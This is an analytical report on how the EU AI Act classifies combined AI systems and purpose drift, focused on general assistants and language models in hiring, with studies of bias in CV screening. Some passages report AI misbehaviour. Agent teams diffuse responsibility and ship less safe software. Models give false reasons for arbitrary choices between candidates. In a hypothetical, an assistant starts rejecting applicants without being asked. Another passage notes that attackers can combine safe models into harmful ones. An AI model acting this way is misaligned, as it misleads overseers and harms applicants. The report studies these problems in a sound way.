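The draft's example of job descriptions shows how adding one function can change a system's classification. According to the European Commission, an AI system that writes a job description from tasks, qualifications and skills a recruiter has already defined is exempt from the high-risk category because this is a narrow procedural task. If the system itself works out which qualifications the job requires, it is high-risk, because those requirements strongly affect who can succeed. A system that derives them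 from past hiring may repeat old discrimination. The system is also high-risk if it gains a function that compares CVs with the description and recommends suitable candidates.

Another company's product could also provide that function. For example, an employer can pass the finished description to its office assistant and have the assistant compare the CVs. The two products then do the same work as the high-risk version of the job-description system, although the writing tool alone is still exempt. If only individual products were classified, the same process would be classified differently depending on how many vendors supplied it. The combined-system rule avoids this.

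### Why the classes of the parts do not settle the class of the whole

Two combinations can belong in different classes even when their parts have identical classes. For example, a CV parser and an interview scheduler are both exempt. One employer connects them to arrange an interview with every applicant. Another configures the scheduler to invite only applicants whose parsed CV shows a university degree. Both employers use the same parts, but the second combination selects people.

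The same is true of test results. A hiring process might have three stages, each of which passes 50% of the group A applicants who reach it and 45% of those from group B. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the process runs as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | B's pass rate so far, divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one stage | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| After two stages | 250 | about 203 | 0.81 |
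| After three stages | 125 | about 91 | 0.729 |

The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, under guidelines that date from 1978 (EEOC, 2024). Each stage passes this test with a ratio of 0.90, but the whole process fails with 0.729. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers.

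The final ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage, as long as testers measure each stage on the people who reach it. Someone can therefore calculate the overall result from the three ratios, but not from knowing only that each stage passed, because three stages with ratios of 0.95 would give about 0.86, which also passes. To keep a three-stage process above 0.80, each stage would need a ratio of roughly 0.93, if all three were equal. The stages may also overlap, and if all three apply the same criterion, everyone who passes the first will pass the others and the final ratio stays at 0.90.

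A process can also select groups at more equal rates than its individual stages do. If one stage passes 60% of group A and 45% of group B, and the next passes 45% of the remaining A and 60% of the remaining B, both stages fail the four-fifths rule, but 27% of each group gets through.

Under the US guidelines, an employer first checks the total selection process for adverse impact, which the EEOC calls the "bottom line", and examines the components if it finds any. If it finds none, federal agencies usually leave the components alone, except, for example, when courts have found a requirement unrelated to the job. This approach suits a pipeline, but it depends on selection data that doesn't exist until the pipeline is in use.

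The four-fifths rule may not survive for long, though the arithmetic is the same whatever threshold the law uses. In July 2026 the EEOC was planning to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It projected a final rule for November, effective in January 2027, but none appears to have been issued by early December. After a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 concluded that the guidelines were unlawful, OPM, the US government's personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations. Rescission would not change the Civil Rights Act, under which employers can still be liable for selection procedures that have an unjustified unequal effect. That liability is also uncertain, because a case about it is on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

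### Fairness under composition

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, examined the problem mathematically. They worked mainly with individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar in the ways relevant to a task have similar chances of a good outcome. Formally, the difference between two people's probabilities of that outcome may not exceed the distance between them, which measures how much they differ in those ways. The distance between two equally qualified applicants is zero, so their chances must be equal.

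In one of Dwork and Ilvento's cases, a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for a single space on a web page, and the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both bid. If the household-goods advertiser bids for a person with probability *p* and the job advertiser with probability *q*, the person sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. Suppose the job advertiser treats two equally qualified people fairly, bidding for each with probability 0.8. If the household-goods advertiser bids for the first half the time and never for the second, the first has a 0.4 chance of seeing the job advertisement and the second has a 0.8 chance. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for practically any two tasks, there are classifiers that are fair on their own but unfair when they compete, however the platform breaks ties.

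A purpose test fits this case poorly. Placing targeted job advertisements is an Annex III use, so an authority would examine the job advertiser's system but would have no reason to examine the system that sells household goods. Yet the unfairness comes from competition between the two systems. Dwork and Ilvento propose that the platform choose one of the two tasks at random and run only that task's classifier. The platform can do this without changing either classifier, although each advertiser reaches fewer people. So the party that controls the connection can sometimes fix a combination that neither supplier could fix alone.

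Another of their examples compares two groups that both have an average 75% chance of passing a test. Everyone in the uniform group has a 75% chance, while half the mixed group are certain to pass and the rest have a 50% chance. If people need to pass only one of two such tests, as when students apply to two colleges, 93.75% of the uniform group succeed, compared with 87.5% of the mixed group. In a hiring pipeline, where people must usually pass every stage, two such tests would pass 62.5% of the mixed group but only 56.25% of the uniform group. A vendor that tested either stage on all applicants would have found no difference between the groups.

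The order in which a system considers people can also matter. If an agent reads applications as they arrive and stops once it has found ten suitable people, later applicants have no chance, however fairly it judges each one. Dwork and Ilvento note that people with friends or relatives at a company tend to hear about vacancies first. Putting all the applications in random order solves the problem if the employer waits for the deadline. No fair method exists if the agent must decide as applications come in, without knowing how many there will be, and someone can manipulate their order.

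These theorems prove that fair parts can combine into an unfair system, but not that this is common. They also apply to classifiers that answer yes or no, whereas the assistant and the parser exchange text. But Dwork and Ilvento cite studies that observed uneven delivery of real advertisements, and they conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system is not enough to call it either fair or unfair. They credit *Fair Pipelines* (2017), an earlier paper by Bower and colleagues, with studying the case in which people must pass every stage.

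More recent research has found similar effects with language models, and not only for fairness. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2025 that an attacker can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that none of them reliably completes alone (described in Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, *Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

### How teams of agents differ from single agents

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams built from the same model, so any difference had to come from the organisation rather than from weaker agents. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models. In two programming tasks, the team had a project manager who assigned subtasks to eight programmers, and the programmers could not write to one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

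In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the software on 100 others, 28 of them sepsis cases. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

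With the model Mythos Preview, sepsis software built by teams of agents had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the other programming task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other. Larger teams also wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. There the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most of the other models.

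To find out why teams scored lower than single agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Their members tended to stay within their own subtasks, and some explained a problem away or left it to others. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Once the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility among team members explained much less of the gap in the news recommender task.

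Some obvious remedies, including a group chat and having agents review one another's code, did not work reliably. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one programmer was responsible for the safety of the finished product and could change any file. This raised the teams' score on the sepsis task by 32 points.

The results are limited evidence about pipelines in general. Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap, tested models from only one company, and set goals that conflicted by design. None of the tasks involved ranking job applicants. Lower safety scores also came with lower costs, so the teams struck a different balance between the two rather than simply failing. But the experiment does show that tests of a single agent can be a poor guide to what several copies of it will do together.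 A pipeline of products from different vendors may well do worse, since these teams had a manager who knew both goals and a shared workspace in which any agent could have tested the whole program.

### Whose purpose is the combined purpose?

The combined-system rule is easy to apply when one company assembles the parts and sells the result. If a software firm sells a hiring suite with a parser, a summariser and a ranker, its brochure and manual state the purpose of the whole suite. But intended purpose is the provider's purpose, and the European Commission does not explain in paragraph 75 whose intention counts when the parts have different providers and nobody has sold the combination.

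The best reading of paragraph 75 is probably that joint outputs can make several systems count as one, but that the combined system is high-risk only if someone intended it for an Annex III use. Because the paragraph refers to "combined intended purpose *or* joint outputs", an authority might try to ignore intention and look only at the effect on decisions. The rest of the paragraph makes that difficult, because it requires the components to be configured for an Annex III use and linked agents to serve an *intended* high-risk purpose.

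When an agent chooses its tools at run time, even identifying the parts of the system is hard. Suppose the assistant can use a catalogue of several hundred tools. When the recruiter asks whom to interview, it finds a CV scorer, uses it once and never calls it again. The combination existed for perhaps a minute, but its provider should have classified it before release. The assistant's vendor could not have listed every possible combination, but it did decide which tools the assistant can reach and which requests it accepts. An authority could reasonably treat the catalogue as part of what the vendor offers. Including a CV scorer in an office assistant's catalogue is some evidence that the vendor intends the assistant to score CVs, much as a customer story about that use would be.

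That argument is weaker if the customer adds the tools. It also doesn't apply to the vendor of a general-purpose tool, such as a calculator or a spreadsheet program. The tool has no Annex III purpose, and the vendor has no way of knowing that an agent is using it to add up applicants' scores.

Agents of different companies can also interact through open protocols, which are technical standards that let one company's agent call another's without a prior agreement. An employer's assistant might request three candidates from a recruitment agency's agent, which might in turn request background checks from a third company's agent. The agency's agent and the background checker are each high-risk on their own if their providers offer them for those purposes, so the combined rule adds little for them. It matters more for the employer's assistant, which only forwards a request and presents three names.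 Under paragraph 75's wording, the assistant belongs to a larger system if the agents' joint output influences who gets the job. But none of the three companies configured that system, and each sees only the messages it sends and receives.

One example in the draft suggests where such a system ends. The European Commission considers that Annex III does not cover software that helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy, because the candidate starts and manages its use, beyond the employer's control and outside the selection process. By the same reasoning, an applicant's own agent would not become part of the employer's system merely by answering the assistant's questions, even though its answers affect the decision. Control is a workable boundary between applicant and employer, but it works less well between companies on the employer's side, where each controls its own agent and no one controls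 the exchange.

Finally, a pipeline may form without anyone designing it. One employee connects the parser to the inbox to save typing. Months later, a colleague has the assistant summarise the parser's tables, and a manager who knows nothing about the parser starts asking for the five best names. The parser and the assistant may not even be technically connected, if someone copies the table across by hand each morning. The pipeline's purpose is clear from the manager's question, but it appears in no manual, contract or brochure, and neither vendor intended it.

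That purpose could plausibly belong only to the employer, whose staff made the connections and asked for the names. An authority could use the manager's requests, the assistant's settings and any internal instructions as evidence of what the employer intended. Under Article 3(12), however, the employer's intention counts only if the employer is a provider, which separate rules determine. The combined-system rule therefore lets an authority classify such a pipeline correctly once it has found it. But the employer would have had to classify it beforehand, when nobody there knew that the three employees had built one system.

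## How does use move away from the stated purpose after release?

A provider classifies its system before release, but people can change how they use it long afterwards. Purpose drift is a gradual or sudden change from the intended purpose to a different actual use. In the hiring example, the vendor's classification of its assistant is out of date by the time the manager asks for the five best names, because the personnel department no longer uses the assistant for the purpose on which the classification was based.

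### Purpose drift, misuse, function creep and statistical drift

Misuse can be a single event, but drift requires people to work outside the stated purpose regularly. A recruiter who once asks the assistant to rank two applicants, out of curiosity, departs from the vendor's purpose, but that alone is not drift. Drift can also be harmless, as when a museum routinely uses an invoice parser to index old letters.

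Statistical drift concerns a model's accuracy. A CV ranker may become less accurate because universities introduce degrees missing from its training data, even though employers still use it as its manual describes. Purpose drift can occur while accuracy on the original task stays the same, but it can also cause errors because a system tested on one group of people may work badly on another.

The concept closest to purpose drift is function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had analysed it. Koops defined it as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. On this definition, small steps add up to a change in kind, which people notice too late to have debated it. The term is also a criticism, and Koops observes that "creep"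 suggests stealth and uncanniness as well as slowness. Purpose drift is more neutral. It includes sudden and obvious changes, and identifying it requires only comparing what people do with a system to the purpose its provider stated.

A provider can therefore end the drift by rewriting its documents. If the assistant's vendor adds shortlisting applicants to its brochure, the intended purpose matches the actual use, and the assistant becomes a high-risk system. Function creep might remain, because applicants could still object to the change in use.

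In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because developers build them to be repurposed. Kornweitz adds that treating creep as an anomaly exaggerates how much control designers have. The argument is fair for a general-purpose assistant but less convincing for a lift controller, which has few other uses.

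Kornweitz also argues that the mere possibility of a use can do harm. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared government retribution because people might suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The Programme said Palantir had no access to personal data. Purpose drift doesn't cover this case, since actual use had not changed.

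According to Kornweitz, Koops proposes regularly assessing what a system does, discussing possible creep, and either justifying a change or making it more acceptable. Two other legal scholars, Fantin and Vogiatzoglou, would build the limits into the software, so that a police system pauses when a new use may be incompatible with its purpose and waits for a person to approve it. Kornweitz replies that a pause can also harm people, such as those who cannot receive documents until the system processes their data.

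### Five routes

The most deliberate shift occurs when a deployer decides to use a system for something new. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, based on performance reviews and attendance records, although nobody trained or validated the model on such data. The department also adds a function that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr's cases are hypothetical, but this one requires no unusual technology.

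Individual staff can also find new uses for a system on their own. In another of Schnurr's scenarios, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. Recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. At a university, teachers use a similar assistant to write exam questions and the sample solutions they later use to mark students' answers. Neither organisation has decided to use AI for selection or marking, and managers may not know how much of the work the assistant does.

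Providers sometimes widen a system's use by adding connectors, memory or other features. Kornweitz cites a case documented by Privacy International, a campaign group, in which AI companies repurposed their software to monitor social distancing in workplaces during the Covid-19 pandemic. A new feature can affect hiring even if it wasn't designed for it. For example, an assistant that stores earlier conversations may mention, when it summarizes a new application, that the manager disliked a previous applicant from the same school.

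A user can widen an agent's reach by connecting more accounts, without any new feature. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through whatever accounts a user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, also acts through connected accounts. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half.

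Suppose a café owner connects such an agent to a calendar in spring and, in autumn, to the mailbox for job applications. The agent can now answer applicants and choose whom to answer first, although its maker has released nothing new and the manual is the same. Drift begins when the agent starts handling the applications, because the connection only makes that use possible.

A model update can change what a system does while its users carry on as before. Schnurr illustrates this with a hospital that chains four systems from different vendors:

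- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B takes that estimate into account when it suggests doses of anaesthetic.
- System C uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward.
- System D helps allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's output.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. But the vendors of B and C validated their products with the old scores. If C sets sensitive alarms for every patient above a 10% risk, and the update lowers a patient's score from 12% to 9%, that patient now gets less sensitive alarms. The new score may well be better, but C could perform worse even though C itself hasn't changed.

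Finally, an agent may take on a consequential subtask while pursuing a harmless goal. An office manager might tell the assistant to schedule all of next month's interviews by Friday. There are 30 applicants but only 20 free slots, so the assistant chooses 20 people to invite, although the manager never asked it to select candidates. Schnurr warns that an agent connected to a company's information systems may contribute to high-risk purposes in this way even if nobody deployed it for them.

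### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change to a system after its release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. If another company makes the change, that company may become the provider.

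The idea comes from product-safety law. The Blue Guide is the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules. Schnurr simplifies its test to whether a change takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so requires new protective measures. The Guide doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change doesn't affect.

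Planning a change in advance can keep it from counting as a substantial modification. For example, the provider of a CV ranker could state in its original assessment that it will retrain the model every quarter on the past year's applications and withhold any version for which the ratio between men's and women's selection rates falls below 0.9. Retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. Releasing a version with a ratio of 0.85 would fall outside the plan, and would be a substantial modification if the change affected compliance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after its sale are likewise not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

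Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose a broader initial assessment, which costs more before the sale but covers more of what happens afterwards. This incentive is sensible as long as the provider tests the changes it plans. If a plan only announces "regular model upgrades", an authority has nothing to measure an upgrade against.

The larger limitation is that Article 3(23) presupposes a conformity assessment, which a general assistant outside the high-risk category has never had. The relevant provision for such a system is Article 25(1)(c), which covers customers who give a system a high-risk purpose and can apply without any technical change. In Schnurr's clearest example, a company sends CVs and a job description to a general-purpose system with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has not altered the system, but has given it a purpose listed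 in Annex III.

| Route | System already high-risk: a substantial modification? | General assistant outside the high-risk category |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer adopts a new use | Usually, if the use is a different one on the Annex III list | Article 25(1)(c) applies if the new use is on the list |
| Staff improvise | Doubtful, because nobody changes the system | Unclear whether the employer has changed the purpose |
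| Provider adds features | Yes, if unplanned and compliance or purpose is affected | High-risk only if the intended purpose now includes a listed use |
| Model update | Yes, on the same conditions | Normally nothing applies |
| Agent takes on a subtask | Doubtful, because nobody changes the system | Article 25(1)(c) fits badly |

Substantial modification therefore works best for new features and model updates, where a provider alters software it has already assessed. It also covers many new uses by deployers. Schnurr thinks one can assume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial, as when the retailer switches its ranker from job applicants to promotions. Expansion within a single listed use is harder to judge. If the retailer only extended the ranker from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies, the system would still select applicants, but it would compare candidates for senior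 management using a profile designed for shop staff.

The definition refers to "a change to an AI system", which makes it hard to apply when only the behavior of people or agents changes. When a recruiter types a new kind of question, or an agent finds a new way to finish a task, the software stays the same. An authority could argue that a system's configuration includes its instructions and connected tools. That argument is reasonable for a standing instruction in a company's settings, but much weaker for a single question from one employee.

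### CERRE's recommendations

Article 96 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr's paper makes six recommendations intended to influence them. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to, though they bear no responsibility for the contents. Such companies gain if routine updates remain exempt, as Schnurr proposes, but the paper also identifies gaps that a vendor might prefer to leave unaddressed.

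The most practical recommendation is to give engineers criteria for deciding when a change affects compliance. Schnurr suggests sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards or the organisation that runs it. The guidelines could then list examples of changes that do and don't affect compliance, as existing guidance on medical-device software does. This would help with a retailer that uses the vendor's settings page to adjust its applicant ranker's scoring weights and lower the cut-off, which changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data.

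Schnurr also asks the Commission to explain when a change of purpose is significant. To stop companies from changing a system through many small steps, the Commission could consider periodic reassessments of whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification. For example, if the ratio between two groups' selection rates starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.02 with each update, no single update looks serious, but after eight the ratio is 0.79. Comparing each version with the original, rather than with the previous one, would reveal the problem. Schnurr notes that the reassessments would add to companies' compliance burden, but that burden seems justified for a system that selects people.

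Schnurr wants guidance on which uses bring general-purpose and agentic systems within the high-risk rules, including when staff change the use gradually through their everyday actions and when an agent's purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Schnurr does not propose a threshold, but warns that a low one could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Periodic reassessment would not help much without something to compare the current use with. One solution would be for an employer to write down what it uses an assistant for when it buys one, and to check that description every few months. That would be much cheaper than a conformity assessment, and the employer would at least see how its use has changed.

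The other recommendations concern cooperation between companies, consistent definitions across EU laws, and the line between testing a system and releasing it. That line affects drift because vendors often test updated models on randomly selected existing users, so two recruiters in the same office might receive different recommendations about the same applicant. Schnurr asks whether the law should treat this as development, which is largely exempt, or as the use of a modified system.

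### The hiring example over a year

Suppose it is 2028, when the rules for Annex III systems will apply. The vendor first sold its assistant in January, and all its documents clearly exclude high-risk uses, so the assistant starts outside the high-risk category.

| Month | What happens | Legal trigger |
|---|---|---|
| January | The employer connects the applicant inbox, and the assistant summarises applications by listing degrees, jobs and dates | None |
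| March | The assistant also finds incomplete forms and asks applicants to complete them | None |
| May | The vendor installs a new model, whose summaries include remarks such as "limited leadership experience" | None |
| July | Two recruiters start asking the assistant how well each applicant fits the job description | Possibly Article 25(1)(c) |
| September | The head of personnel instructs staff to have the assistant recommend five people for every vacancy | Article 25(1)(c) |
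| November | Told to keep the inbox clear, the assistant begins to reject applicants it has not recommended | Doubtful under Article 3(23) |
| December | The employer makes this its standard procedure, and staff stop reading the rejected applications | Probably Article 3(23) |

The changes up to March would be harmless even in a product sold to recruiters. The European Commission's draft treats software that returns incomplete forms to applicants as a candidate for the filter. The Commission's web page of employment examples also exempts a tool that only checks applicants' professional accreditations against official registers.

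In May, the summaries start to contain judgements. Under the draft guidelines, analysis that influences who reaches the next stage counts as filtering. Yet no trigger applies, because there is no assessed high-risk system to modify, the vendor's documents still exclude hiring, and the employer has asked for nothing new. Some applicants may already be losing interviews because of an update that neither company connects with recruitment.

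In July the recruiters ask for an assessment of how well a candidate fits a job description, which the Commission counts as a high-risk use under Annex III. It is uncertain whether two people's habit counts as the employer changing the intended purpose. The Act does not set a dividing line, but a sensible one would be when managers know of the habit and let it continue.

After the September instruction, the assistant clearly counts as evaluating candidates. Staff still make the final choice, but on the Commission's reading, a system evaluates candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision. The employer should have completed a conformity assessment before the assistant produced its first list under the new procedure.

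Applicants would probably consider automatic rejection the most serious step, but it doesn't change the classification, because the system has been high-risk since September. It could still be a substantial modification. In November the assistant acts without any change to its software or settings, so that definition fits poorly. In December the employer removes the human check, and Schnurr lists changes to human oversight among those that may affect compliance. Unless the September assessment provided for this, the employer would probably need a new one. If the employer never carried out an assessment in September, it has no plan to compare the change against and has been running a high-risk system unlawfully for three months.

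## How are general models used in hiring, credit and infrastructure?

An AI office assistant can compare job applicants, read a borrower's bank statements or summarise the alarms in a waterworks control room. Annex III lists all three areas but covers each to a different extent. A hiring tool is covered if its purpose is to influence who gets a job. A lending tool is covered only if it assesses people rather than companies, and an infrastructure tool only if it has a safety role. Researchers have measured how language models perform when they rank CVs or decide on mortgages, but it is much less clear how often employers, lenders and utilities use general models for such tasks.

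### Hiring: what point 4(a) covers

Point 4(a) of Annex III names three activities in recruiting and selecting people: placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission reads them as examples, so software that influences hiring in some other way can also be high-risk.

In its draft guidelines, the Commission interprets recruitment broadly, as starting when an employer looks for potential candidates, even if it has not yet announced a vacancy, and ending when the parties conclude a contract. Selection includes choosing self-employed people, so a website that ranks plumbers for consumers needs the safeguards required for high-risk systems if the ranking affects who gets work.

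Point 4(a) covers job advertising only if it is targeted. When software places an advertisement for nurses on a nursing website because of the site's subject, every visitor can see it, and the software is not covered. If the software instead chooses who sees the advertisement based on their browsing and personal characteristics, the people it leaves out may never hear of the job.

On the Commission's reading, a tool evaluates candidates if it assesses their suitability, merit or potential by any method, including a written judgement. It need only "appreciably influence" the decision about who gets the job, for example by drawing up a shortlist or putting some applicants first. One of the draft's examples is a background checker that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews the results, but an employer with thousands of applications may exclude the "high risk"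 group before anyone opens their files.

The filter is meant for tools that do not *materially* influence the outcome, and the Commission doesn't explain whether an influence can be appreciable without being material. The question matters less for recruitment, because the profiling exception already excludes most tools that evaluate applicants from the filter.

### How many recruiters use general assistants?

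*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI to filter and rank candidates, citing a World Economic Forum article and a newspaper report. The figure does not separate general assistants from software sold for hiring.

Software sold for hiring is common. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, which faces a US class action over alleged discrimination. The purpose test works well for such products because their vendors advertise them for recruitment.

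The evidence about general assistants is mostly anecdotal. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use ordinary language models for hiring without adapting them, but they note that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get. They also mention reports of individual recruiters who do this without their employer's approval. A survey of employers would probably miss those recruiters.

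Surveys can also mislead when their questions are too general. An employer that reports using AI in recruitment may mean that its staff polish vacancy notices with an assistant, or that the assistant decides which applications they read. Readers can learn almost nothing about how common consequential uses are from a percentage that combines the two.

A more useful survey would ask recruiters which product they used, whether they gave it applications, what it returned, and whether anyone looked at the applicants it ranked last. Without such data, one can say only that some recruiters use general assistants to rank applicants and that no technical barrier prevents others from doing the same.

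### Can a language model pick the better candidate?

To find out, Castleman and colleagues needed pairs of CVs for which they knew the right answer. They collected 186 job descriptions from the recruitment platform Greenhouse and had two language models write CVs that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made worse versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and better versions by adding the same number of preferred ones. For example, if a job requires Python, SQL and a degree, an applicant with all three should beat an otherwise identical applicant who lacks SQL.

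Nine general models compared the pairs, and each could decline to choose. The table shows how often six of them picked the better candidate. Two models wrote the CVs, and each range covers the results for both sets.

| Model | Candidates one qualification apart | Candidates three apart | Share of errors in which the model chose the worse candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |
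| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |

For most models, the low scores in the second column come from declining to choose between the candidates, not from guessing at random. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the nine, which chose the worse candidate in about 18% of all pairs, compared with about 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

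An employer who asks for five names does not give the assistant the option of declining to choose. If GPT-4o mini guessed at random wherever it had declined, it would pick the better candidate in roughly three-quarters of the closest pairs. Castleman and colleagues think close pairs are common in competitive hiring, where many applicants have nearly the same qualifications.

The results may overstate how well the models would do in practice, since accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points on anonymised real CVs, and by 6 points on jobs outside computing. But a current assistant would probably make fewer mistakes, because all nine models are at least a year old and the larger and newer ones did better. The test also covers only easy comparisons, in which one candidate has everything the other has and more. When one applicant has the better degree and the other has more experience,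 no answer is correct by construction.

Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates whose CVs differed only in wording and in signs of race and gender, such as names or awards. The right answer was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 99% of cases and GPT-5 in 98%, but Gemma 3 12B declined in 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%. Models that did choose sometimes gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" for two CVs with similar formatting. This is a problem for human oversight because a recruiter who reads only the explanation cannot tell that the choice was arbitrary.

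### Do models favour some groups of applicants?

Gao and colleagues adapted a classic method for measuring discrimination by employers. They took 6,006 real US job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. A model was given one applicant at a time and output yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

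GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, the oldest of the fourteen models, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of all pairs. The gap was 1.6 percentage points in an earlier field experiment with real employers that Gao and colleagues used as their benchmark.

Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B), and the other four showed no clear difference. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

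Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They tested only one model from 2023, so the trend over time is uncertain, but the models clearly differed. Llama 3.3 70B showed practically no racial gap, while another model in the Llama family showed the largest. Castleman and colleagues likewise found that several models chose White men least often when they had to pick between equal candidates, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences.

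A vendor that replaces the model inside its office assistant may therefore change which applicants benefit, even if the instructions stay the same. The year-long hiring example included such an update in May, when no legal trigger applied.

With 5,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 3 percentage points means 150 fewer interviews for one of them. Whether the US four-fifths rule would flag this gap depends on how selective the employer is. Acceptance rates of 50% and 47% give a ratio of 0.94, which passes, while 10% and 7% give 0.70, which fails.

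The test is simpler than real use. The jobs were entry-level, the models could answer with only one word, and the researchers switched off the hidden reasoning of the GPT-5 models. An assistant that reads full CVs and compares fifty of them at once could behave differently in either direction.

### Applications written by AI

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a majority of job seekers also use language models to prepare their applications. An employer's AI assistant may therefore be judging text written by the same model it runs on.

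Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models favour CVs they wrote themselves, which would give some applicants an advantage (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*). They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common and had seven models produce their own versions. When the models judged the CVs, most favoured their own versions over the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. On a measure adapted from fairness research, this bias was between 67% and 82% for the major models.

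In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If those who wrote their own had a 10% chance, the others would have a 12.3% to 16% chance. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own CVs over those written by other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent preference. Xu and colleagues also tried instructing models to ignore where a CV came from, and taking a vote among several models, including smaller ones that are worse at recognising their own writing. These two remedies reduced the bias against human CVs by 17% to 63%.

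Pagan and colleagues studied a market in which every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, half of them a strong match for the job and half a moderate one. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

When the evaluating models saw only the letters, the choice of writing model raised or lowered scores by up to about half a point on average. When they also saw the CV, the most favoured writing models gained only 0.12 points, which is small compared with the 2.25-point gap between strong and moderate candidates on their CVs alone.

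The model an applicant uses to write a letter can still change who gets an interview. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used a model the evaluator scored low and weaker candidates used one it scored high, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their places. Every evaluator marked down letters from the two small models that run on an applicant's own laptop. Pagan and colleagues included these models to represent people who don't pay for a subscription, so the disadvantage may fall on poorer applicants.

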